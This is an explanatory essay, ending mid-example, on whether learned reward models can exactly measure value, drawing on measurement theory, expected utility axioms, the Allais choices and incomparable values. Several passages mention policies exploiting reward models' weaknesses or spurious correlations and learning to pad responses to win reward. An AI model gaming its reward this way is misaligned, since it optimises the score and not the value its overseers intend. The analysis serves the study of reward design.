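# Can learned reward functions be exact measures of value for AI systems?

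## What would it mean for a reward function to measure value exactly?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to an outcome, an action or a response. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, developers train the system to make that number large. For a board game, they can write a simple rule that gives one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody has written such a rule for a helpful answer to a medical question or a fair summary of a court case. Developers therefore fit a neural network, called a reward model, to human judgements and use its output as the reward. The method built around this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become the main way to bring large language models into line with people's wishes, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

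A reward model outputs a single number, and developers take a higher number to mean a better response. This resembles a measurement, such as a length in metres. But the metre is an exact standard of length, while a function learned from human judgements may be only an approximate record of what people liked. Whether such a function can be an exact standard of value depends on how reward models are made and on what measuring is.

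### From comparisons to a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. People then write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Imitation is limited because good answers take time and money to write, and there is rarely a single correct text for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness. Comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

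So in the next stage, annotators only compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the output of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, replies only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replies that as of its last update the president is Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the latest sources are worth checking. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. Developers gather many such pairs. They take a pretrained language model, replace the final layer, which would produce words, with one that produces a single number, the reward, and adjust the network so that the responses people chose tend to get higher rewards. They usually assume that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between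 their rewards, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model.

The final step uses the reward model to train the language model, which is now treated as a policy, a rule for choosing what to say. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better.

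Annotators in this procedure choose which of two outputs is better, and the network turns those choices into numbers. The procedure is designed this way because people can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better but cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score. The evidence therefore consists only of comparisons, yet developers average, subtract and maximise the resulting numbers. Measurement theory, a field shared by mathematicians, psychologists and philosophers, studies when comparisons justify using numbers in these ways.

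### How rods get their lengths

The standard illustration uses straight, rigid rods. Without a ruler, we can lay two rods side by side to see whether one is longer or they match. We can also lay two rods end to end to make a longer rod, which can itself be compared with others. A *representation* assigns numbers to the rods in a way that preserves these observed relations. If f(a) is the number assigned to rod a, then f(a) should be greater than f(b) exactly when a is longer than b, and the number for a and b laid end to end should be f(a) + f(b).

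We can construct such an assignment by laying many copies of a short rod end to end. If another rod reaches past 480 copies but falls short of 481, its length is between 480 and 481 times that of the short rod. Using a shorter rod for the copies narrows the interval. A ruler works the same way, with printed marks in place of the copies.

The procedure works only if the rods meet certain conditions, which Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and the mathematician Otto Hölder in 1901. The side-by-side comparison must order all the rods, without cycles. Replacing a rod in a row with a longer one must not make the row shorter. The way rods in a row are grouped must not affect its length, and a row must be longer than any of its parts. If one rod is longer than another, some rod must be short enough to fit into the gap. Finally, enough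 copies of any rod, placed in a row, must be longer than any other single rod. A *representation theorem* is a proof that, when conditions like these hold, a suitable assignment of numbers exists.

A *uniqueness theorem* then specifies how much choice remains in assigning the numbers. For rods, multiplying a suitable assignment by a positive factor gives another suitable one, and any two suitable assignments differ only by such a factor, just as a length in centimetres is 2.54 times the same length in inches. Squaring the numbers doesn't give a suitable assignment because it preserves their order but not their sums. For example, two rods of length 1 make a row of length 2, but the squares of these lengths are 1, 1 and 4, and 1 + 1 does not equal 4.

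The one remaining choice is the unit, which people settle by agreement. A prototype sanctioned in 1889, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) still keeps, once defined the metre. BIPM's *Historical perspective* recounts that a definition based on the wavelength of light from krypton 86 replaced the prototype so that laboratories could realise the metre more accurately, and that a definition based on the speed of light followed in 1983. Under the current wording, given in BIPM's *SI unit*, a metre is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that "standard" can mean either the rule that defines the unit or the object or procedure that puts the rule into practice. The rule is exact because people stipulated it, but the objects and procedures that apply it, such as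 tape measures and experiments with krypton lamps, are not.

A reward model seems more like the tape measure, since it is an instrument built from data and can be wrong. It also has no obvious counterpart to laying rods end to end, because nobody knows what it would mean to join two answers so that their values add. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because thermometers work even though temperatures do not add when two liquids mix. Expected utility theory also avoids the need for such addition by using gambles between outcomes.

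### Scale types and meaningful statements

In 1932 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science began studying whether human sensation can be measured. Years later, its 19 members were still about as divided as when they started. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) proposed resolving the dispute by distinguishing several types of scale. A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers would leave their information intact. Four types matter for reward functions: ordinal, interval, ratio and absolute. Stevens named the first three in that paper, along with a "nominal" type in which numerals are only labels, like those on football shirts. He added the absolute type later.

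| Scale type | Permitted changes to the numbers | What the evidence fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order only | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant (a positive affine transformation) | Everything up to the choice of zero and unit | Celsius temperature, longitude |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Everything up to the choice of unit | Length, mass |
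| Absolute | None | Everything | The number of eggs in a box |

Numbers on an ordinal scale are the easiest to overinterpret. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe for turning a preference ranking into numbers. The first item gets any positive fraction, say 1. If the person prefers the second item, it gets a half more, 1.5. If the third falls between them, it gets their average, 1.25. These numbers contain only the order of the three items, though the decimals make them look like careful measurements. Any strictly increasing function of the numbers would represent that order equally well.

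A statement about measurements is *meaningful* in the technical sense if its truth does not change when one permitted scale replaces another. "Twice as hot" is not meaningful in this sense when temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An object at 60 °C has twice the Celsius reading of one at 30 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 140° and 86°, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio changes because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. Ratios of differences stay the same. A rise from 30 °C to 60 °C is three times as large as a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which is again a ratio of three. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies each reading by 9/5 and adds 32. The 32 cancels when one reading is subtracted from another, and the 9/5 cancels when one difference is divided by another. An interval scale such as Celsius therefore supports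 claims about ratios of differences, but not about ratios of the values themselves. Narens and Luce warn that this kind of invariance may not be all there is to meaningfulness, and that nobody has fully worked out when it suffices, but it is still a very useful test for catching bad claims.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses the rewards 2, 4 and 8. If the scale is ordinal, these rewards only rank the responses from worst to best, and 2, 4 and 5 would give the same ranking. If it is an interval scale, they also show that the step from the middle response to the best is twice the step from the worst to the middle. Multiplying every reward by 3 and adding 10 gives 16, 22 and 34, and the second step is still twice the first, at 12 and 6. We can say that the middle response is twice as good as the worst only on a ratio scale, which has a real zero of value. The figure 8 would mean something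 by itself only on an absolute scale.

Training uses these differences because it maximises a policy's average reward, with each response weighted by its probability. Suppose one policy always gives the middle response and another gives the worst or the best with equal chance. With rewards of 2, 4 and 8, the second policy averages 5 and beats the first, which gets 4. With rewards of 2, 4 and 5, the second averages 3.5 and loses, so training would favour the opposite policy even though the ranking of the responses is the same. Multiplying the original rewards by 3 and adding 10 gives 16, 22 and 34, and the second policy wins again, with an average of 25 against 22. Maximising average reward therefore makes sense on an interval scale but not on an ordinal one, which fixes only the ranking.

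Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) illustrate this problem in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* with an imaginary congressman, Wright, who has a bill for federal aid to schools. The bill denies money to districts that practise racial discrimination. It has one chance in three of passing with that clause and is practically certain to pass without it. Wright ranks the full bill first, the weakened bill second and defeat last. He cannot decide what to do from the ranking and the odds alone. He also needs to know how much more he values the full bill than the weakened one, compared with how much more he values the weakened one than defeat. If the first difference is more than twice the second, he should hold out for the full bill; if less, he should drop the clause.

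*RRC* (2026), a study of how to build rewards from rankings, finds a similar dependence inside the training algorithm. How strongly training favours one sampled response over another depends on the normalised gaps between their rewards. The strengths are in the right proportions only if those gaps are proportional to the true differences in quality.

Reward models have no agreed unit or zero. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how a range of them scored one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores differed strikingly in scale and range. That is harmless by itself, since Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ in unit and zero, and a formula converts one to the other. The models' rankings of the answers were all positively correlated but still differed substantially, which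 is more worrying because changing the unit or zero cannot alter a ranking. If two models rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about which is better.

### Three requirements

A reward function would measure value exactly only if three conditions held. *Determinacy* requires that a scale of value exists and that the evidence determines it to the degree its use requires. Training on average reward requires at least an interval scale. *Accuracy* requires that the fitted numbers are close to that scale wherever they are used. *Validity* requires that the scale measures value rather than something that merely correlates with it.

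A determinate scale can still be inaccurate. Stevens said that scales of the same type can be good or bad, and that "no scale used by mortals is perfectly free" of bias and imprecision. A cheap tape measure and a laser both measure length on a ratio scale, but they differ in accuracy. The phrase "wherever they are used" also matters, because training leads a policy to produce responses unlike any the annotators compared, and a network that is accurate on familiar responses may be very inaccurate on new ones.

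Measurements are accurate if they are close to the true value and precise if they are close to each other. Accuracy is harder to check than to define, because for most continuous quantities nobody can observe the true value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists can only compare imperfect measurements with one another, so they would not notice a bias common to all of them. The philosopher Paul Teller goes further and denies that quantities such as the speed of sound in air have perfectly definite values, since every specification leaves out some detail about the air. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect a reward model to be more exact than measurements in physics. It is fairer to ask that a reward model, like a good ruler, have a known scale type and a small, known error, and measure the quantity it is meant to measure.

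A reward function can meet every other condition and still lack validity. One that counts the words in a response more than meets determinacy, since counting gives an absolute scale. It is perfectly accurate on familiar and unfamiliar responses alike. It also gets the South African example right, because the annotator preferred the much longer answer. But it is useless as a measure of how good an answer is, and a policy trained on it would learn to pad its responses.

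The encyclopedia quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom's definition of validity, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The word counter does not meet this definition, because making an answer truer or kinder without changing its length does not change the word count. Real reward models are subtler but can have the same fault. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard design as prone to picking up spurious correlations, features that accompany preferred answers in the data without making them better, which training can then exploit. A reward model can fit the data closely and still have this fault. Psychologists who design questionnaires treat validation as a separate task, because good agreement between the answers and a statistical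 model does not establish what the questionnaire measures.

### Preference, pleasure and what is good

"Value" in the statement of validity can mean at least three things. A score might record what people *prefer* (what they would choose), how they *feel* (the pleasure or distress a response brings), or what is *good*, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys it.

What a person prefers, what they enjoy, and what is good can easily differ. Suppose someone asks a language model to comment on a business plan. One response praises the plan, and the other points out a flaw that would make it fail. The praise is nicer to read, but the person prefers the criticism because they want the plan to succeed. Now suppose the plan is to sell worthless insurance to pensioners. The person is still right to prefer the criticism given their aims, but it helps them commit fraud and may be the worse response. An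 annotator's click on the criticism records the preference, but not how the person felt or whether the response was good.

Philosophers have not always distinguished preference from pleasure. Davidson and colleagues quote Philip Wheelwright, who doubted that the pleasure of reading a book could be twice, or one and a half times, that of taking a walk. Wheelwright starts with a preference for the book and moves within a sentence to the greater pleasure it would give, treating the preference as simply a report of that pleasure. They also quote Ralph Barton Perry on the intensity of interests and preferences and C. I. Lewis on the intensity of pleasures and pains. All three thought these could be ranked but not measured in any stronger sense.

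Davidson and colleagues reply that the sceptics Wheelwright and Perry asked for too much by assuming that measurement must yield meaningful ratios, as it does for length. Moving the zero meridian from Greenwich to Palomar in California would change the ratio between the two places' longitudes from zero to infinity, yet longitude can still be measured. Preference might likewise have an interval scale without a natural zero. The reply is convincing, but it answers only the objection to determinacy, and the same paper shows how little the form of a scale reveals about what it measures. Its conditions for a rational ranking hold for economic systems under "preferred to", but also for pains under "more painful than", cars under "more expensive than" and mountains under "higher than". A theorem that derives a scale from these conditions therefore applies to all four.

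Annotators supply choices, and even their preferences have to be inferred from these. Davidson and colleagues suggest treating a preference as a lasting disposition and particular choices as evidence for it. A choice can misrepresent the preference, as when a person clicks the wrong button or tires towards the end of a long session. Inferring pleasure or goodness from preferences takes further argument, which more comparisons cannot supply.

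### The call for a measurement theory of AI

Developers seldom mention scale types when they report numbers about AI systems. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they should, and describes the testing of AI as "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Perrier argues that research groups with home-made metrics cannot compare or build on each other's results, that established engineering tools for reliability and risk analysis require variables with a known scale type, and that regulators and auditors need standard ways to measure compliance and risk.

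Perrier sorts some familiar figures by type of scale. A place on a leaderboard is ordinal, since it shows that one model beats another but not by how much. A capability score from a suitable statistical model might reach an interval scale, and the energy used in training has a ratio scale. Perrier also proposes that anyone claiming to have measured something should declare four things: the things measured and the relations among them, the numbers used and their structure, the mapping from the first to the second, and the changes to the numbers that would preserve the information. The proposal is a sketch, and it concerns properties of AI systems, such as capability, more than the value of what they produce. It may also be too narrow. Rizza points out that mappings of this kind are only part of measurement theory, and that expected utility does not fit the pattern neatly because it assigns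 numbers to outcomes and probabilities to events together.

We can still make the four declarations for a reward model. The things measured are responses, and the relation among them is that people chose one over another. The numbers are the real numbers, with both their order and their differences, since training uses both. The mapping is the trained network. Developers who maximise average reward must declare positive affine transformations as the permitted changes, which is justified only if people's preferences have enough structure to fix a scale of that type.

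## What must preferences be like for one reward function to represent them?

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what structure preferences need to fix an interval scale. Their theory concerns preferences over *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which has one outcome with probability 1. A language model's policy is also a lottery, because it gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. Choosing between two policies therefore means choosing between two lotteries over responses.

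### Four axioms and a scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences between lotteries. Bowling, Martin and colleagues explain them using apples, bananas and chocolate as examples in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022).

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone offered an apple or a banana may be equally happy with either, but cannot have no view at all.
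- *Transitivity.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and a banana to chocolate, prefers an apple to chocolate.
- *Independence.* Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
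- *Continuity.* If someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, there is a break-even coin. It pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and its weighting makes it exactly as good as a banana.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. The person weakly prefers lottery A to lottery B (likes it at least as much) exactly when u(A) is at least as great as u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Any two such functions differ only by a positive affine transformation (multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant), so they measure utility on an interval scale, which is the kind of scale that training on average reward needs.

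We can measure utility with break-even coins, much as we measure length with copies of a short rod. Give the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0. If the person is indifferent between a banana and a coin that pays an apple 70% of the time and a chocolate otherwise, the banana's utility must be 0.7, the coin's average utility. If we had given the apple 50 and the chocolate 10, the banana would get 38, which is again 70% of the way from the chocolate to the apple. We choose the two starting numbers, and the person's choices determine the rest. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm for this that sorts the outcomes by preference and then closes in on each break-even point by binary search.

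Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single utility, such as a reward of "7", has meaning only by referring to a preference relation.

Lotteries also turn a claim about the size of a difference into a choice that someone can make. Suppose that A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D:

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Moving terms across gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). Half of the left side is the expected utility of a fair coin flip between A and D, and half of the right side is that of a fair coin flip between B and C. The claim therefore holds exactly when the person is indifferent between the two flips. Bowling and colleagues extend this to unequal differences. If A exceeds B by α times as much as C exceeds D, the person is indifferent between a weighted coin that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and otherwise D, and one that gives B with the same probability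 and otherwise C.

Congressman Wright's problem is a case of this with α = 2. Let A be the full bill and D defeat, and let the weakened bill be both B and C. With one coin, the full bill has a one in three chance of passing. With the other, the weakened bill passes however the coin lands. Those were Wright's actual options, so his decision depended on a factor of two. Annotators of language models compare two definite responses, not lotteries over responses, so the usual data contain no choices of this kind.

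### Rewards that arrive step by step

A model that scores a finished response can serve as u directly. Much of reinforcement learning instead gives a reward at every step and adds the rewards up. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received over time. Bowling and colleagues asked what preferences must be like for this to be true.

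In their account, a system alternates between observing and acting. An observation and the action that follows it form a step, and a sequence of steps is a *history*. The preferences are between lotteries over histories. They may belong to the system's designer rather than to the system, which is the relevant case when a machine is trained on people's judgements.

The four axioms already give every history a utility. We could simply define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But working out that reward could require a memory of everything that had happened. Standard methods use a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, *temporal indifference*. Write t·A for lottery A with the step t placed in front of it, and ~ for indifference. For each step t there must be a number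 γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B,

p(t·A) + (1 − p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1 − p)A, where p = 1/(1 + γ(t))

By the rule for unequal differences, this means that t·A exceeds t·B by γ(t) times as much as A exceeds B. Putting the same step before two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it must shrink all such differences in the same proportion and can never reverse one. When γ(t) is 1, the differences stay the same. In that case, suppose a fair coin decides whether a delivery robot has an easy afternoon or a hard one, and an hour's wait must come before one of the two. The axiom requires the robot's owner not to care which afternoon the wait comes before.

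The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ that meet three conditions. The function u represents the preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The empty history, ε, has utility 0. And for every step t and history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is thus the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Most of the proof is short. We shift the utility function that the four axioms guarantee so that u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) as the utility of a history containing only t. Applying the fifth axiom with h in place of A and ε in place of B, then multiplying through by 1 + γ(t), gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) is 0 and u(t) is r(t), this is the formula above. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem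 in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Abel and Ho also ask what the sequence of rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 means. If γ is ½ at every step, we can find its value by working backward. The last step is worth 4, the last two are worth 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, the last three are worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0, and the whole sequence is worth 2 + ½ × 0 = 2. So the sequence is exactly as good as a single step with a reward of 2.

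The reward r in this theorem is unique up to a positive factor, so it is a ratio scale and not just an interval scale. The extra information comes from fixing the empty history at zero. A step has a positive reward if a history containing only that step is better than no history. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change the goal. If a robot loses one point for each step it spends in a maze, with no discounting, its best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the robot gains one point per step, so its best policy is to stay inside forever.

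This zero is partly a convention. Without the condition that u(ε) = 0, we could add a constant c to u and (1 − γ(t))c to the reward for each step t, and still represent the same preferences. The zero also doesn't matter for a language model that receives one score per finished response, because an interval scale is enough in that case.

Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a system passes through two rooms, and its designer wants its action in the second room to differ from its action in the first. The better action in the second room depends on what the system did in the first, so a reward that depends only on the latest step (a Markov reward) can't express this goal. Designers can often fix this by including the relevant part of the past in the description of each step. A reward model that takes a whole conversation as input already has that information. But Subramani, Williams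 and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that many methods for learning rewards assume a Markov reward can express the task.

### The Allais choices

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Completeness is doubtful if some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared, a possibility that needs separate treatment. The best-known challenge to independence comes from two pairs of gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. They are easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

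| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose 1A over 1B, because it makes them rich for certain. Many of the same people choose 2B over 2A, because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is five times as large. Suppose a utility function fits both choices. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing 1A over 1B means that

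u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5)

Choosing 2B over 2A means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other. We have assumed nothing about how much anyone values money, so no choice of utilities can reconcile them. The table shows why these preferences violate independence. Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks, so under independence they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, 1A is the same gamble as 2A, and 1B is the same as 2B.

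Allais thought these choices could be reasonable. Someone who picks 1B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and the disappointment is part of the result. Someone who picks 2B and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway. A utility function can represent these choices if we treat "nothing, after giving up a certain million" as a different outcome from "nothing". But then the value of an outcome depends on the gamble it came from, which a function that scores only the outcome leaves out.

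*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reviews 81 experiments from 29 studies and calls the pattern "fragile". It is likely to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, but the review found that it tends to reverse under some other designs. A systematic reversal would still violate expected utility, because choosing 1B and 2A produces the same contradiction with both inequalities reversed.

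Independence can also fail for goals that designers choose deliberately. A natural safety rule is to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average rate of harm within some limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the limit is 1%. Policy A causes harm 1% of the time and has a helpfulness of 5, while policy B causes harm 2% of the time and has a helpfulness of 9. The rule ranks A above B because B exceeds the limit. Now mix each policy half and half with a harmless policy whose helpfulness is 5. The mixture with A has a harm rate of 0.5% and a helpfulness of 5, and the mixture with B has a harm rate of 1% and a helpfulness of 7. Both are within the limit, so the rule now ranks the mixture with B higher. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward function can represent the rule, although many people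 would call it sensible.

### People whose choices go round in circles

No utility function can represent the preferences of a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because u(A) would have to be greater than itself. Such cycles can arise from pooling the judgements of several people who are each consistent, but individuals produce them too.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who chose lottery A over B and B over C would get A rather than C. Eighty-three percent accepted this rule, while only 11% accepted an opposite rule that would give them C. Everyone then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Among those who had accepted transitivity, 43% broke it. The independence rule was just as popular, and 75% of those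 who accepted it broke it.

Nielsen and Rehbeck picked their questions to produce as many violations as possible, so we shouldn't expect the same rates in everyday choices. Some of the cycles may also be noise, since 46% of the people who accepted the rule of always choosing the same way between the same two lotteries broke it. Someone who wavers between nearly equal options will sometimes choose in a cycle without having a settled cyclical preference, but an annotator's record would contain the cycle either way.

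### Outcomes too bad to trade

Preferences violate continuity if someone considers an outcome so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that expected utility can still represent preferences that satisfy the other three axioms but not continuity, if each utility is a list of numbers rather than a single number. People then compare these lists *lexicographically*, by the first number that differs.

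*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple condition under which preferences need exactly two numbers. Under its "Safety First" axiom, any lottery with a chance of one particular disastrous outcome, however small, is worse than every lottery with no such chance. This breaks continuity. If the better of two safe options is mixed with the disaster, the mixture is worse than the other safe option when the chance of disaster is above zero and better when it is zero, so no chance of disaster makes the two equally good.

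If the usual axioms hold among safe outcomes, each safe outcome gets a safety number of 0 and an ordinary utility, and the disaster gets a safety number of −1. A lottery's safety number is then the negative of its chance of disaster. The lottery with the higher safety number is preferred, and ordinary utility decides only between lotteries with exactly the same chance of disaster. Suppose a bold plan has a 0.1% chance of disaster and large benefits, while a cautious plan has a 0.09% chance and almost no benefits. Their safety numbers are −0.001 and −0.0009, so the cautious plan ranks higher, and it would still rank higher if the bold plan's benefits were a thousand times larger.

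A designer could try to imitate this with one number by attaching a huge penalty to the disaster. With a penalty of a million points, raising the chance of disaster by one in 100 million loses 0.01 points on average, so a benefit of 0.02 points outweighs it. With a larger penalty, the same benefit would still outweigh a small enough increase in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that one number may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. A designer may be able to work out how small the differences in risk can get in such an environment.

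Lexicographic rewards are otherwise well behaved. They obey a formula like that of the Markov Reward Theorem, with lists of numbers as rewards and matrices as discounts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting in a finite environment, one fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting point. Ordinary rewards also have this property, but goals with constraints may not. The evidence also determines the two numbers, except for a few allowed changes. We may stretch or shift either one, and we may add any multiple of the safety number to the ordinary utility, because ordinary utility matters only when the safety numbers are equal.

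Such preferences may be rare. Someone who drives across town for a better dinner accepts a slightly higher chance of death for a small pleasure, so they do not treat even their own death this way. Shakerinava and colleagues say that objectives which cannot be traded off may be less common in practice. But if someone does hold such a preference, a reward model with a single output cannot represent it, however many comparisons it is trained on.

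### Corrected preferences

Defenders of the axioms can accept all the evidence about how people choose. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them, and that the theorem assumes only that the goals can be expressed rationally. On this view, the axioms are norms for preferences that someone has thought through, not descriptions of snap choices. The statistician Leonard Savage at first made the Allais choices, then changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error" in his preferences.

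Other people sometimes do the same. In the last part of their experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the choices they had made. The participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. Across the six axioms in the study, participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts and simply dropped the axiom in 13%. In 37% they left the conflict as it was.

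These averages hide large differences between axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data to test whether people revised their choices more often to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. People did so for transitivity and for the principle that removing an unchosen option should not change someone's choice, but there was no clear difference for independence. In a separate online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed 31% of conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues add that in other experiments people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it.

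People may reject independence on reflection, or they may not see the conflict even when someone points it out. Bayle and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and another of their results supports it. In the original experiment, 90% of people accepted the rule that they should take a lottery with better chances at every level of prize. Of these, 85% broke the rule, and they showed no clear tendency to revise towards it either. Hardly anyone can want worse chances at every level, so a failure to revise is weak evidence that someone rejects an axiom. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether violations are mistakes or intentional. There is a fairly good case that people accept transitivity as a norm, but it is an open question whether they accept independence, which the interval scale also needs.

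The defence creates a problem for reward models, because the scale then represents the preferences annotators would have after correction, not the ones they express. Researchers can try to collect corrected preferences, as Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* by showing people their inconsistent choices between hypothetical gambles and letting them reconsider. Reward models are usually trained without this step. Their scores are always transitive because they are numbers, so the scores are no evidence that the annotators' judgements were transitive.

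The developer also can't work out the corrected preferences from the axioms alone. Suppose an annotator prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A. Any three scores must contradict at least one of these judgements. Reversing the judgement between C and A gives the ranking A, B, C, reversing A and B gives B, C, A, and reversing B and C gives C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive and puts a different response first, and on reflection the annotator might endorse any of them, or none. Collecting more judgements helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with a systematic pattern such as Allais's, where a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the uncorrected preference.

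## What if some values cannot be compared?

People can correct preferences that run in a circle, but a missing preference may not be a mistake. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps. The standard example against it comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the Second World War, one of his students had to choose between joining the Free French forces in Britain and staying in France with his mother, who badly needed him. Even if the student had known exactly what each option involved, he might still have found neither better.

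### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers use *incommensurable* and *incomparable* interchangeably for such cases, but Ruth Chang distinguishes them in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Two things are incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable, on the usual understanding, if neither is better and they are not equally good.

The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, even though the diagonal is plainly longer. Similarly, there may be no unit for what an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement adds more. Incommensurable things can therefore still be ranked. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, because a shared unit would rank them.

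Chang concludes that incommensurable values undermine expected utility theory, which needs a numerical measure of value. This does not follow, at least for preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume a unit but constructed one from the odds at which a person is indifferent between a gamble and a sure outcome. Someone who has no idea how to measure friendship in money may still be able to say what risk of losing a friend they would accept for a given sum. Incomparable options are a more serious problem because some of these questions then have no answer.

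### The small-improvement argument

A person who cannot choose between two options may simply find them equally good. Philosophers separate the two cases with the small-improvement argument, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces back to a hint by Savage in 1954. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) applies it to dessert:

1. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you.
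2. You add whipped cream to the pie. It now tastes better to you than the plain pie did.
3. You compare the pie and cream with the sorbet. Still, neither tastes better.
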